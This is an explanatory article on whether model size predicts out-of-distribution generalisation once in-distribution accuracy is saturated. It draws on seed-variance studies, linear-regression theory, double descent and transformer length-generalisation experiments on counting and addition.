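# Does parameter count predict out-of-distribution generalisation when every model already fits the training and test data?

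## What the question means and why ordinary test accuracy cannot answer it

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a trained machine-learning model to give correct answers on data that differ systematically from its training data. Parameter count, the number of adjustable numbers inside the model, is the simplest measure of the model's size and a common rough guide to its quality. It becomes hard to use as a guide when models of very different sizes all answer nearly every ordinary test question correctly, but some of them fail on longer inputs or on data from a new source. Whether parameter count helps predict which ones fail is a narrower question than whether bigger models are better, and the evidence on it is much messier.

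### The terms

A model is a function whose output depends on its parameters, most of which are called weights. Training starts the weights at random values and adjusts them in small steps, usually by gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error on a set of training examples with known answers. A model that fits all or nearly all of the training examples interpolates the training data. This proves little by itself, because a lookup table would fit them too. Researchers therefore set some examples aside before training and score the finished model on those. These held-out examples come from the same source as the training data and are usually called in-distribution (ID) data.

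*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) writes P_tr(X, Y) for the probability distribution of the training inputs and their answers, and P_te(X, Y) for that of the test data. If the two are equal, held-out accuracy is a fair estimate of future accuracy. If they differ, there is a distribution shift, and the test data are out-of-distribution (OOD). The survey gives the example of a recommender system that learns from users in the United States and then serves other countries. It also notes that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, and that a model can hardly handle every reasonable shift at once. An OOD score therefore describes performance under a particular shift, and any claim that parameter count predicts the score is also specific to that shift.

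Addition is a clear case. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers (the network design behind most current language models) on sums of numbers up to 35 digits long and tested them at 40 digits. New sums within the 35 digits are ID data. The 40-digit sums are OOD data, even though the rule for adding is the same at both lengths. Solving them is an example of length generalisation.

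A network is a stack of layers, and it can grow in depth (more layers) or in width (larger layers). Networks of different shapes can therefore have the same parameter count. If each of L layers turns w numbers into w numbers through a full table of weights, the network has about Lw² parameters, so sixteen layers of width 100 and four layers of width 200 both have about 160,000. These two networks may behave differently on unfamiliar data. Two networks of the same shape can also differ, because each training run has a seed, a number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the examples. A new seed gives a different trained model with the same parameter count.

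### When the ordinary score varies, and when it has stopped varying

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that, on many image benchmarks, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rises with in-distribution (ID) accuracy along a nearly straight line when models vary in ID accuracy, say from 70% to 95%. Changing a model's size moves it along that line. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for the losses of language models. Size then predicts OOD accuracy because it predicts ID accuracy, so the parameter count adds little once the ID accuracy is known.

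That route is unavailable when the ID score is saturated, meaning so close to its maximum that it no longer separates the models being compared. (Accuracies of 99.9% and 99.99% differ by a factor of ten in error rate, but on a test of 1,000 examples the expected number of mistakes is 1 versus 0.1.) If size still matters among such models, it must be because it affects which solution training finds. Many settings of the weights fit the same data, and the architecture and training method together make some of these settings more likely than others. This tendency is called inductive bias, and changing a model's size may well alter it.

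In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained transformers of many sizes to predict hidden words in artificial text. They generated the text from a random grammar, which let them calculate the lowest loss that any model could reach. Above about 9 million parameters, the loss was almost the same at every size, but the models' internal features were not equally useful. The accuracy of a simple classifier trained on those features for a follow-up task rose from 40.4% to 50.5% as the models grew.

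A small network's solution also exists inside a larger network, because one can set the extra weights to zero or duplicate the small network's weights. Training the larger network could have found that solution but did not. Liu and colleagues think this is because the random noise in gradient descent pushes the weights towards flat regions, where small changes to them barely affect the loss, and because a larger network contains flatter solutions than a smaller one.

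This is decent evidence that size can affect which solution training finds, but it is not yet evidence about shifted data, because the follow-up task used text from the same artificial grammar. The effect was also easy to override. When Liu and colleagues added a training objective meant to spoil the features of a 235-million-parameter model, the loss hardly changed, but accuracy on one task fell from 49.2% to 42.3%, below that of an ordinary 9-million-parameter model.

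### One hundred copies of BERT

One direct way to measure how much variation in generalisation parameter count leaves unexplained is to hold it fixed and retrain the model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) did this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, using BERT, a 2018 language model that was then a standard starting point for language research. Their version has about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, though its design is still about as clear as any.

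The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. The models were trained on MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs. The OOD test was HANS, a set of pairs that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) designed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* so that shortcuts would fail. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. This usually gives the right answer for the MNLI pairs where that happens, but it fails on "the doctor visited the lawyer" followed by "the lawyer visited the doctor".

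McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, all starting from the same pretrained weights. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on held-out MNLI data ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, it ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. On another HANS category, with sentences such as "the judge behind the manager saw the doctors", it ranged from 4% to 76%.

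Any formula that takes parameter count as its only input gives all 100 copies the same prediction, so it cannot explain any of the spread between 0% and 66%. The ordinary test score does not usefully explain the spread either. Size may still shift the whole distribution of outcomes up or down, but this experiment could not show that because it included only one size.

The models' MNLI scores barely differed, but at 84% they were well below 100%, so the spread on HANS might be related to the 16% of MNLI cases that BERT got wrong. Earlier work makes that less likely. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian trained 50 copies of a network on an artificial symbol-replacement task. Every copy scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but scores on the most variable OOD test ranged from near 0% to over 90%.

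The spread also reflected different ways of solving the task, not just noise around one. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) blended the weights of the same 100 models in pairs, measuring the loss along a straight line from one model's weights to the other's. The loss stayed low between models in the same group, but rose and then fell between models from different groups. The two main groups matched two kinds of behaviour on HANS, with one treating a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words and the other relying on shortcuts that involve grammatical structure. Juneja and colleagues also found that flatness poorly predicted good behaviour on HANS, which is some reason for caution about applying Liu and colleagues' explanation to shifted data.

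Models have since become much better at HANS. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters largely avoided the shortcuts when its prompt included a couple of solved examples. The amount of pretraining also mattered, so the result does not isolate the effect of parameter count.

Results still vary between seeds in larger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a 2-billion-parameter speech recogniser six times on recordings of read English, changing only the seed. Word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the same sort, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, which covers a much wider range of speakers. The run with the lowest error rate on read English had the highest on Common Voice. With an 8-billion-parameter version, the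 differences were 0.06 points on read English and 2.66 on Common Voice. These figures don't establish that larger models are steadier, because the larger model had only three runs and the gap between best and worst tends to be smaller with fewer runs.

### Underspecification

The general name for this situation, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with about equally good held-out performance. The paper calls this set of predictors F*. Underspecification is a problem when the predictors in F* behave differently under a distribution shift. A pipeline that responds only to in-distribution (ID) performance cannot favour the ones that do well under the shift, so incidental choices such as the random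 seed determine which predictor it returns.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The pairs β = 0.5, D = 4 and β = 0.35, D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.25 and fit the early data equally well. But they predict different peaks, because infections peak when the susceptible share of the population has fallen to 1/(βD), which is 50% for the first pair and about 29% for the second. Their paper shows two such fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

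So underspecification can occur in small models too. A large parameter count makes it unavoidable in one sense, because a problem with more parameters than data points has many exact solutions, just as a system of equations does when there are more unknowns than equations. But we can't tell from the number of solutions which ones training will find. A bigger model could have more bad solutions available and still find them less often.

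D'Amour and colleagues contrast this kind of OOD failure with structural failure, where a shortcut is so predictive in the training data that a model must use it to get the best possible ID score. For example, a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information outside the photograph, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on held-out data. Under structural failure, every retrained copy should go wrong in roughly the same way, whereas copies from an underspecified pipeline vary in their OOD behaviour.

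Retraining with new seeds is therefore an easy diagnostic. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and their ordinary test accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, all the copies did much worse and also differed more from one another. The mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The BERT experiment also showed both effects. On HANS pairs that depend on the passive voice, none of the 100 copies got more than 4% right, so changing the seed would not have fixed the failure.

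### Three claims about size

People who say that size matters for generalisation may mean that a model needs some minimum size to generalise, that larger models generalise better on average, or that size predicts how individual models rank. Each claim needs different evidence, and each can be true even if the next is false.

HANS is again a convenient example. In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) trained BERT and two related families, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on MNLI at several sizes. The table gives each model's average accuracies over three to sixteen runs. A model that always takes the shortcuts scores 50% on HANS.

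| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI accuracy (ID) | HANS accuracy (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 67.4% | 50.0% |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 84.2% | 69.2% |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 85.5% | 70.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.0% | 82.1% |

Within the BERT family, a model seems to need a minimum size before HANS accuracy improves. Accuracy barely changes up to 42 million parameters, then climbs. This threshold does not apply to ALBERT, which has far fewer parameters for its depth because it reuses one set of weights across its layers. With 11 million parameters, it does as well as BERT-base with 110 million. The larger version within each family is better on average, but parameter count is a poor guide across families. For example, RoBERTa-base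 matches BERT-large, which is nearly three times its size.

These results don't test the saturated case, because MNLI accuracy rises too. In-distribution accuracy accounts fairly well for the rows that don't fit the parameter trend, since ALBERT-base and BERT-base have similar scores on both tests despite a tenfold difference in parameters. Training details also matter. Bhargava and colleagues note that published HANS scores for BERT-base had ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%, while their own code gave 69% with the same architecture.

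A claim about minimum size says that no run below some threshold succeeds, so one successful run below it refutes the claim. The claim also has to name the right quantity. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, one-layer transformers reached perfect in-distribution accuracy but failed on longer sums at every width tested. The minimum there appears to be one of depth, which a wide one-layer model can fail to meet however many parameters it has.

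A claim about average performance requires many seeds at each model size, especially because OOD scores often form two clusters, one of failed runs and one of successful runs, with few scores in between. The mean can then rise because a larger share of runs succeeds or because the successful runs improve, and a plot of the means cannot distinguish between the two. The mean can also stay flat or fall once models exceed the minimum size.

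Someone choosing between two finished models needs parameter count to rank them, which is the most demanding kind of prediction. Suppose that 30% of runs succeed at a small size and 60% at a large one, a large average effect. If we draw one run of each size at random, the large model succeeds where the small one fails with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the reverse happens with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. In the remaining 46% of cases, both succeed or both fail. Choosing the larger model is sensible here, but 58% of the time it does no better than the smaller one.

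## A linear model in which size helps, hurts or does both

In linear regression, we can work out by hand how OOD error depends on parameter count. ID error can also be exactly zero at every size, which experiments with neural networks only approach.

### Directions that the training data leave open

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, so it has one parameter per feature. Write x for the list of features, w for the trained weights and w* for the weights that give the right answer. On a single input, the prediction is wrong by (w − w*)·x. Squaring this and averaging over the shifted inputs gives

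OOD error = (w − w*)ᵀ S (w − w*)

where S is the covariance matrix of the shifted inputs. If the features have mean zero, its entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, measure OOD error in the same way. ID error has the same form, with the covariance of the training inputs in place of S. The weights are identical in the two formulas, so any difference between ID and OOD error comes from the two covariance matrices.

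Suppose two features are equal in every training example. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and (10, −9) then all make the same predictions, because the training data determine only the sum of the two weights. If the features are also equal in all the held-out data, no ID test can distinguish these solutions. Their predictions differ when a shift makes the two features differ. Any model with more weights than training examples can likewise change its weights in some directions without changing its predictions on the training data.

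The exact fit that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. Each step changes w by a combination of the training inputs, so it never moves w along an open direction. If w starts at zero, training ends at the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. For the two equal features, that solution is (½, ½).

### One target and d copies of it

Let the target be a quantity x₁ with mean zero and E[x₁²] = 1. The model receives d features that all equal x₁ in training, but not x₁ itself. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the data, and the minimum-norm solution gives each feature a weight of 1/d. The model then has zero training error and zero ID test error for every d.

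Now let the data shift. The first m copies gain independent noise of variance s, and any further copies go dead and read zero. To apply the formula, list the clean x₁ as a coordinate of its own, next to the d copies. Then w* = (1, 0, …, 0) and w = (0, 1/d, …, 1/d). (Using the first noisy copy as the target would measure the error against a corrupted answer.)

Up to d = m, every copy still carries the signal, and averaging d independent noises leaves an error of s/d. Beyond that, the prediction contains only m/d of the signal, and the error is

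(1 − m/d)² + ms/d²

where the first term comes from the missing signal and the second from the noise. For m = 4 and s = 1:

| Parameters (d) | ID error | OOD error from missing signal | OOD error from noise | Total OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

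The fifth copy, though dead, helps because it lowers the weight on each of the other four from 1/4 to 1/5. Noisy features should get less weight than clean ones, and the best weight for m copies with noise of variance s is 1/(m + s), which here is 1/5. The error is therefore lowest at d = m + s. Further copies shrink the prediction too much, and the error rises towards 1, the error of always predicting zero.

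Other choices of m and s can make the error move in only one direction as d grows. If m is at least as large as the biggest model, no copy dies and the error is s/d, which falls as d grows. If m = 1 and s = 0, one copy stays perfect and the rest die, so the error is (1 − 1/d)², which is 0, 0.25 and 0.56 at d = 1, 2 and 4. Size helps in the first case and hurts in the second, although both have the same training data and ID test data. No rule based only on parameter count and ID score could be right about both, because the cases differ in the shift.

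The result also depends on how training chooses among the exact fits. A method that put all the weight on the first copy would have an OOD error of s at every size. Random starting weights also affect the error, because gradient descent doesn't change the part of them that the training data leave undetermined. If each starting weight has variance τ², this adds sτ²(d − 1) to the average OOD error while d ≤ m. With the common choice τ² = 1/d, this increase cancels the benefit of averaging, and the average OOD error is s at every size up to m. Different seeds also give different OOD errors despite identical ID scores, as they did for the 100 copies of BERT.

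### Double descent is a different turn

The turn in this example is easy to confuse with double descent, the best-known non-monotonic relation between model size and test error. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet18 image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after giving 15% of the training images a wrong label. As width grew, the test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The peak came at about the interpolation threshold, the size at which the networks first fitted all their training data.

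Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that effectively only one model fits the data at the threshold, and that forcing it to fit a few wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. A larger network can fit the data exactly in many ways, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels with less damage. They regard this as an intuition for deep networks, but there is a proper derivation for linear models.

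*Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) traces the peak to the smallest singular value of the matrix of training inputs. The singular values measure how strongly the inputs vary along different directions. Fitting the weights involves dividing by these values, so one close to zero greatly magnifies any noise in the labels. The smallest singular value is closest to zero when the number of features is about equal to the number of examples.

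Two formulas show how sharp the peak is. Let N be the number of examples, P the number of parameters and σ² the variance of the label noise. For ordinary regression on Gaussian inputs with P < N − 1 and no shift, *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) gives an error of σ²P/(N − P − 1). With 100 examples, that is about σ² at 50 parameters, 10σ² at 90 and 98σ² at 98. When P > N, the noise term in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) is σ²/(c − 1), where c = P/N. It falls from 10σ² at c = 1.1 to σ² at c = 2 and 0.11σ² at c = 10. A shift multiplies the first formula by the ratio of shifted variance to training variance, averaged over directions, which makes the errors larger or smaller but doesn't move the peak.

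Double descent cannot explain the turn in OOD error among the d copies. A single weight already fits the training data, so even the smallest model is at or past the threshold. There is no label noise to magnify, and the ID error, which would normally show a double-descent peak, stays at zero. Also, more parameters lower the error after a double-descent peak, whereas in this example they eventually raise it.

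Double descent can still mislead researchers who study OOD error. *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (2023) shows that the OOD error of linear denoising models can have its own double descent, even when the test data lie outside the subspace that contains the training data. If the smallest models in a comparison only just fit their training data, the larger ones may look more robust simply because they are further from the peak in error.

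The position of that peak depends on more than parameter count. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. This complexity grows with both training time and model size. They found that more training data, more label noise and data augmentation all moved the peak towards larger models. Without label noise, the peak flattened to a plateau on CIFAR-10 but remained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

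### When more random features help

The copies example is artificial, but there is also theory for less contrived features. Most of it concerns covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between input and target does not. Several of the results use random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights stay at their random starting values, so that training adjusts only the output weights. Widening the hidden layer adds parameters without changing the input data.

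Tripuraneni and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs and a linear target with label noise. They let the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of random features go to infinity in fixed proportion, which gives exact formulas for the error. They split the error into bias, the error of the average prediction over redraws of the data and the random features, and variance, the spread of predictions around that average. Past the interpolation threshold, where models fit the training data exactly, the bias stays constant and the variance never rises with size, so larger models never have higher error. If the shift leaves the overall scale of the inputs unchanged and moves input variance towards directions that varied little in training, the gap between OOD and ID error also never grows with size.

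Another of their theorems limits how strongly this result supports larger models when scores are saturated. Past the threshold, OOD error is an exact linear function of ID error, with a slope and intercept that do not depend on size. Once the ID error is known, parameter count therefore gives no further information about OOD error, much as on the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers.

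Tripuraneni and colleagues found a case where OOD error rises with size. The shifted inputs had a quarter of the variance of the training inputs, the hidden units used the unusual function x·exp(−x²), and training included a fixed ridge penalty on large weights. A model trained with such a penalty does not fit its training data exactly, so this case does not show that size hurts interpolating models. The rise also disappeared when they tuned the penalty for the shifted data.

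Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, come closer to the saturated case. They too study minimum-norm random-feature models, but under conditions for benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts new ID data almost as well as possible. This typically requires inputs that vary a lot in a few directions and a little in a great many others, so that the fitted noise spreads thinly over the low-variance directions. The shift adds an independent random vector, comparable in size to the input, to each input and leaves the true function unchanged.

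As the number of examples grows, the excess ID error goes to zero, but the excess OOD error does not. If D is the input dimension, P the number of random features and τ the strength of the shift, it is at least a constant times

σ²τ (D/P + q)

where q is the share of the input variance that lies in the low-variance directions. Widening the model reduces D/P but not q, so there is a floor below which extra parameters cannot push the error. The upper bound has a D/P term as well, along with others that do not depend on P. With different unspecified constants in the two bounds, the theorems don't strictly prove that each increase in width lowers the error.

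Hao and colleagues partly fill that gap with simulations. They used 40 training examples and 40 input dimensions, ran 500 repetitions at each width, and found that OOD error fell as they added random features. The theorem requires the input dimension to be at least the fourth power of the number of examples, which is 2.56 million for 40 examples. The result is mildly encouraging because the effect evidently does not need such a high input dimension.

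Averaging the predictions of several independently drawn models also lowered the error, and the gain from averaging shrank as the individual models got wider. This suggests that width helps mainly by averaging out the randomness of the features, as in the s/d part of the copies example. The D/P term is also proportional to the label noise σ², so it would vanish if the labels had no noise, and this argument would then give no reason to expect wider models to perform better.

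### When size means more input dimensions

In plain linear regression, the only way to add parameters is to add input features, which changes the data as well as the model. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, also under benign overfitting. The analysis assumes that k high-variance directions carry the signal, the remaining directions have low variance, and the shift rescales the variance along these directions without rotating them.

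Let the shift multiply the variance of the signal directions by α and that of the others by β. Up to constant factors, and in units of the label noise, the variance part of the error is

ID: k/N + N/R  
OOD: αk/N + βN/R

where R is the effective number of low-variance directions, equal to P − k if they all have the same variance. The N/R terms shrink as the dimension grows, while the k/N terms do not.

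One of Mallinar and colleagues' simulations used N = 60, k = 10, α = 2 and β = 0.1. For P = 110, the formulas give an ID error of roughly 0.77 and an OOD error of roughly 0.39, so the model does better on the shifted data. For P = 1,010, they give 0.23 and 0.34, so it does worse. The simulation showed the same crossover. It happened because ID error fell faster than OOD error as the dimension grew, not because size raised OOD error. Extra dimensions protect only against shifts in the low-variance directions. The αk/N term is the same at every size, so a large enough shift in the signal directions hurts big and small models alike.

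Mallinar and colleagues also tested whether this carries over to neural networks, where input dimension and parameter count can vary separately. They trained three-layer networks on 200 examples until the training loss was almost zero, with hidden layers of 512 or 2,048 units and inputs of 20 or 2,000 dimensions. The networks responded to shifts much like the linear model only when the inputs had 2,000 dimensions, not 20. Hidden-layer width made no qualitative difference. The experiment covers only two widths and synthetic Gaussian data, but it is direct evidence that results about dimension in linear models need not apply to parameter count in networks.

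Tang and colleagues drop the assumption that shifts do not rotate the directions. They find that the OOD error still shrinks with more data at the same rate as the ID error, provided that the shifted inputs do not vary much more than the training inputs in the low-variance directions. Only the total amount of that variation matters, not how it is divided among the directions. More low-variance directions in the training data also make the bias less sensitive to such shifts.

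If the shifted inputs vary strongly in those directions, the guarantee fails. Tang and colleagues construct a case where all directions have equal variance under the shift, and the excess error of ridge regression then shrinks no faster than 1/√N, whatever the penalty. Principal component regression, which finds the high-variance directions and fits weights only on those, achieves 1/N. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, these rates give 0.01 for ridge regression and 0.0001 for principal component regression. The comparison concerns ridge regression rather than exact interpolation, but it shows how much the training method can matter when the true signal lies in a few directions and the shift magnifies errors in the others.

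### When size stops mattering, and why the example turns

Reliance on a misleading cue can also stay constant as model size changes. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) splits each input into a core part that determines the label and a spurious part that only correlates with it, such as a boat and its blue background. The paper measures reliance on the spurious part by replacing the core part with an unrelated one and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label, which is zero if the model ignores the spurious part.

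They prove that a very wide random-feature model makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with a ridge penalty of

λ̃ = a/N + bλ/P

where λ is the actual penalty in training, and a and b depend on the input dimension and the activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies. With λ = 0, the only term that contains P disappears. Once the model is wide enough for the theorem to apply, further parameters leave its reliance on the spurious part essentially unchanged. The activation function still matters. In one comparison, the common function tanh corresponded to a penalty of about 0.05 and produced clear reliance on the spurious part, while a nearly linear function corresponded to about 0.005 and produced almost none.

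OOD error falls and then rises with size in the copies example, but not in any of these results for exact interpolation. One reason is that each random feature is a random mixture of all the inputs, so the thousandth is no more likely to fail under a shift than the first. In the copies example, every feature after the m-th fails, so a larger model has a greater share of features that fail.

The shift in this example also changes the relation between the model's inputs and the target, so it is not a covariate shift in those inputs. In training, the target equals the average of the copies. Once the copies are noisy, the best prediction from two of them with s = 1 is two thirds of their average. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) calls this kind of change posterior drift and argues that it deserves at least as much study as covariate shift. The paper cites evidence that posterior drift may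 be more common than covariate shift in tabular data, where missing variables and hidden confounders can alter the relation. In this example the missing variable is the clean x₁, since the model receives only copies of it.

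## Counting and adding beyond the training length

In the linear model, a formula gives the OOD error at every size. No such formula exists for a transformer trained by gradient descent, so researchers have to measure the effect of size by training many copies at each size and counting how many generalise to longer inputs. Counting and addition suit this approach because small transformers can master both at the training lengths.

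The earlier example of 40-digit sums comes from the largest experiment of this kind, by Zhao and colleagues. Their paper first appeared in 2025 as *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, then at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026 under its present title.

### The two tasks

In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and must write every number from the first to the second. After "5, 9 >", it should write "5, 6, 7, 8, 9" and stop. Length here means how many numbers the model writes, so this example has length 5.

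Both tasks come from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023), which describes a procedure that counts correctly at any length. The procedure reads the two numbers a and b from the prompt, then compares the latest number written with b. It stops if they match and otherwise writes the next number. Other procedures give the same answers on short sequences. For example, a model could calculate b − a at the start and track how many numbers remain. If no training sequence is longer than 30, this could work every time in training but fail at length 60, where b − a is larger than any difference the model has seen. The training data affect which procedure a model learns. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found no length generalisation when every training sequence had the same length.

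Addition needs some help with formatting. Transformers write from left to right, but the leading digit of a sum can depend on carries from all the digits after it. Writing the answer backwards removes this problem, since each digit then depends on two digits of the input and one carry. The model must also find the right two digits in a long string, so each digit gets a label, known as an index hint. The sum 34 + 28 becomes

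a0, 3, a1, 4, +, a0, 2, a1, 8, >, a1, 2, a0, 6

with the units digit of 62 first. The labels start at a random point in a longer list, so that training also covers the labels needed for longer sums.

Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on both tasks, varying either width or depth while holding the other fixed. They widened the models by adding attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier positions in the text. Each head adds 64 to the width.

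| | Counting | Reversed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Training lengths | 1 to 30 | 1 to 35 |
| OOD test length | 60 | 40 |
| Seeds per size | 250 | 200 |
| Widths | 64, 128, 256, 384, 512, 640, 768, 1,024 | 64, 128, 256, 384, 512, 640, 768 |
| Layers while width varies | 4 | 6 |
| Depths | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 |
| Width while depth varies | 512 | 512 |
| A run succeeds if its OOD accuracy is | above 50% | above 20% |

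That comes to roughly 5,800 trained models. (For counting, the paper's appendix gives the fixed width as 512, but a caption lists four heads, which would make it 256.) Accuracy means exact match, so one wrong digit makes an answer wrong.

### Ten runs that all add perfectly up to 40 digits

Earlier work suggested that the random seed matters a great deal when models learn addition. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained a 25-million-parameter transformer ten times on reversed sums of up to 40 digits. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All reached near-zero training loss and perfect accuracy on new sums within the training lengths. On 100-digit sums, the best run scored over 98%, while two scored close to zero.

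A further 15 runs combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders. Accuracy on long sums varied a lot between data orders even when the starting weights were the same, although some starting weights did well in almost any order. OOD accuracy also went up and down during training, long after ID accuracy had settled. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found similar instability in reversed addition when models also trained on longer examples of related tasks. Five runs that differed only in their starting weights performed quite differently on reversed addition at those lengths.

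Zhou, Alon and colleagues also compared models with 2, 5, 25 and 268 million parameters, and found that performance did not consistently rise or fall with size. When training covered the longer sums, going from 25 to 268 million parameters helped with two ways of encoding a digit's position and hurt with two others. With the best of the four encodings, a 5-million-parameter model got 80% of 100-digit sums right, more than the 268-million-parameter model. The 2-million-parameter model did worse than the others on long sums, but beat the 5- and 25-million-parameter models when training stopped at 10 digits.

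This result is hard to interpret because the comparisons use the best of five runs at each size, which can show that a size is capable of succeeding but not how often it does. If 30% of runs succeeded at one size and 60% at another, the chance of at least one success in five runs would be 83% and 99% respectively, so a doubling of the success rate would barely show. The four models also differ in both width and depth, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

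### A minimum size, and then better odds

Zhao and colleagues used much larger samples, which show both the probability of success and where it rises above zero. On the counting task, every one-layer model, at all the widths they tried, had nearly perfect accuracy at length 30 but failed at length 60.

Addition also had a minimum depth and width. With the width fixed at 512, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. With the depth fixed at six layers, they first appeared at a width of 128 (two heads). By the Lw² rule, the two-layer models of width 512 have more than five times as many parameters as the six-layer models of width 128. Only the smaller models produced highly successful runs, so parameter count ranks these two designs in the wrong order.

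Zhao and colleagues call this threshold the minimum capacity for the task. Strictly, 200 failures in 200 runs only suggest that the success probability is below about 1.5%, and a different training recipe might move the threshold. But there is a plausible reason for a minimum in depth. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues express procedures such as counting in a small programming language designed for transformers, where each line takes up at most one layer. A procedure whose steps depend on one another may need several layers, and extra width doesn't obviously supply them. (The argument is only suggestive, because it gives an upper limit on the number of layers.)

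The distribution of scores changes abruptly at the threshold. Below it, the runs form one cluster of failures. Just above it, some runs do very well while others still fail, with few in between. The successful runs appeared at the high end straight away, whereas Zhao and colleagues had thought the failing cluster might rise gradually and then split.

They measured the change with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the scores at one size would have to move to match the distribution at another. For addition, the distance to the largest model's distribution dropped most sharply where the first successes appeared. After that, the distribution shifted gradually as a growing share of runs succeeded and the average score of the successful runs rose.

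In an earlier workshop paper, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2024), Zhao, Saphra and Kakade reported that depth affects the chance that a run succeeds, while width raises the scores of successful runs. In the later results, width also affects the chance of success, since it determines whether six-layer adders ever succeed and greatly changes the success probability in counting.

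### Why one scaling curve leaps and another climbs

Most scaling studies train one model at each size and join the scores into a curve. Zhao and colleagues drew these curves for individual seeds and looked for those with the most sudden and the steadiest improvement. They used two existing measures, "breakthroughness" and "linearity", which both divide the range of the scores by a typical change in score between neighbouring sizes. Linearity uses the root mean square of those changes, while breakthroughness uses the square root of their median square.

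If the scores at five sizes are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.92 and 0.93, the median step is 0.01 despite the jump from 0.02 to 0.92. Breakthroughness is therefore 93, while linearity is only about 2. If the scores rose from 0 to 0.93 in equal steps, both measures would be 4.

On the counting task, seed 93 gave the most sudden curve and seed 205 the steadiest, though only the seed differed between them. Reusing a seed at another size doesn't produce related starting weights, so each point on a curve is in effect a new random draw from the distribution of results at that size. A curve jumps when one draw comes from the cluster of failing models and the next from the cluster of successful ones.

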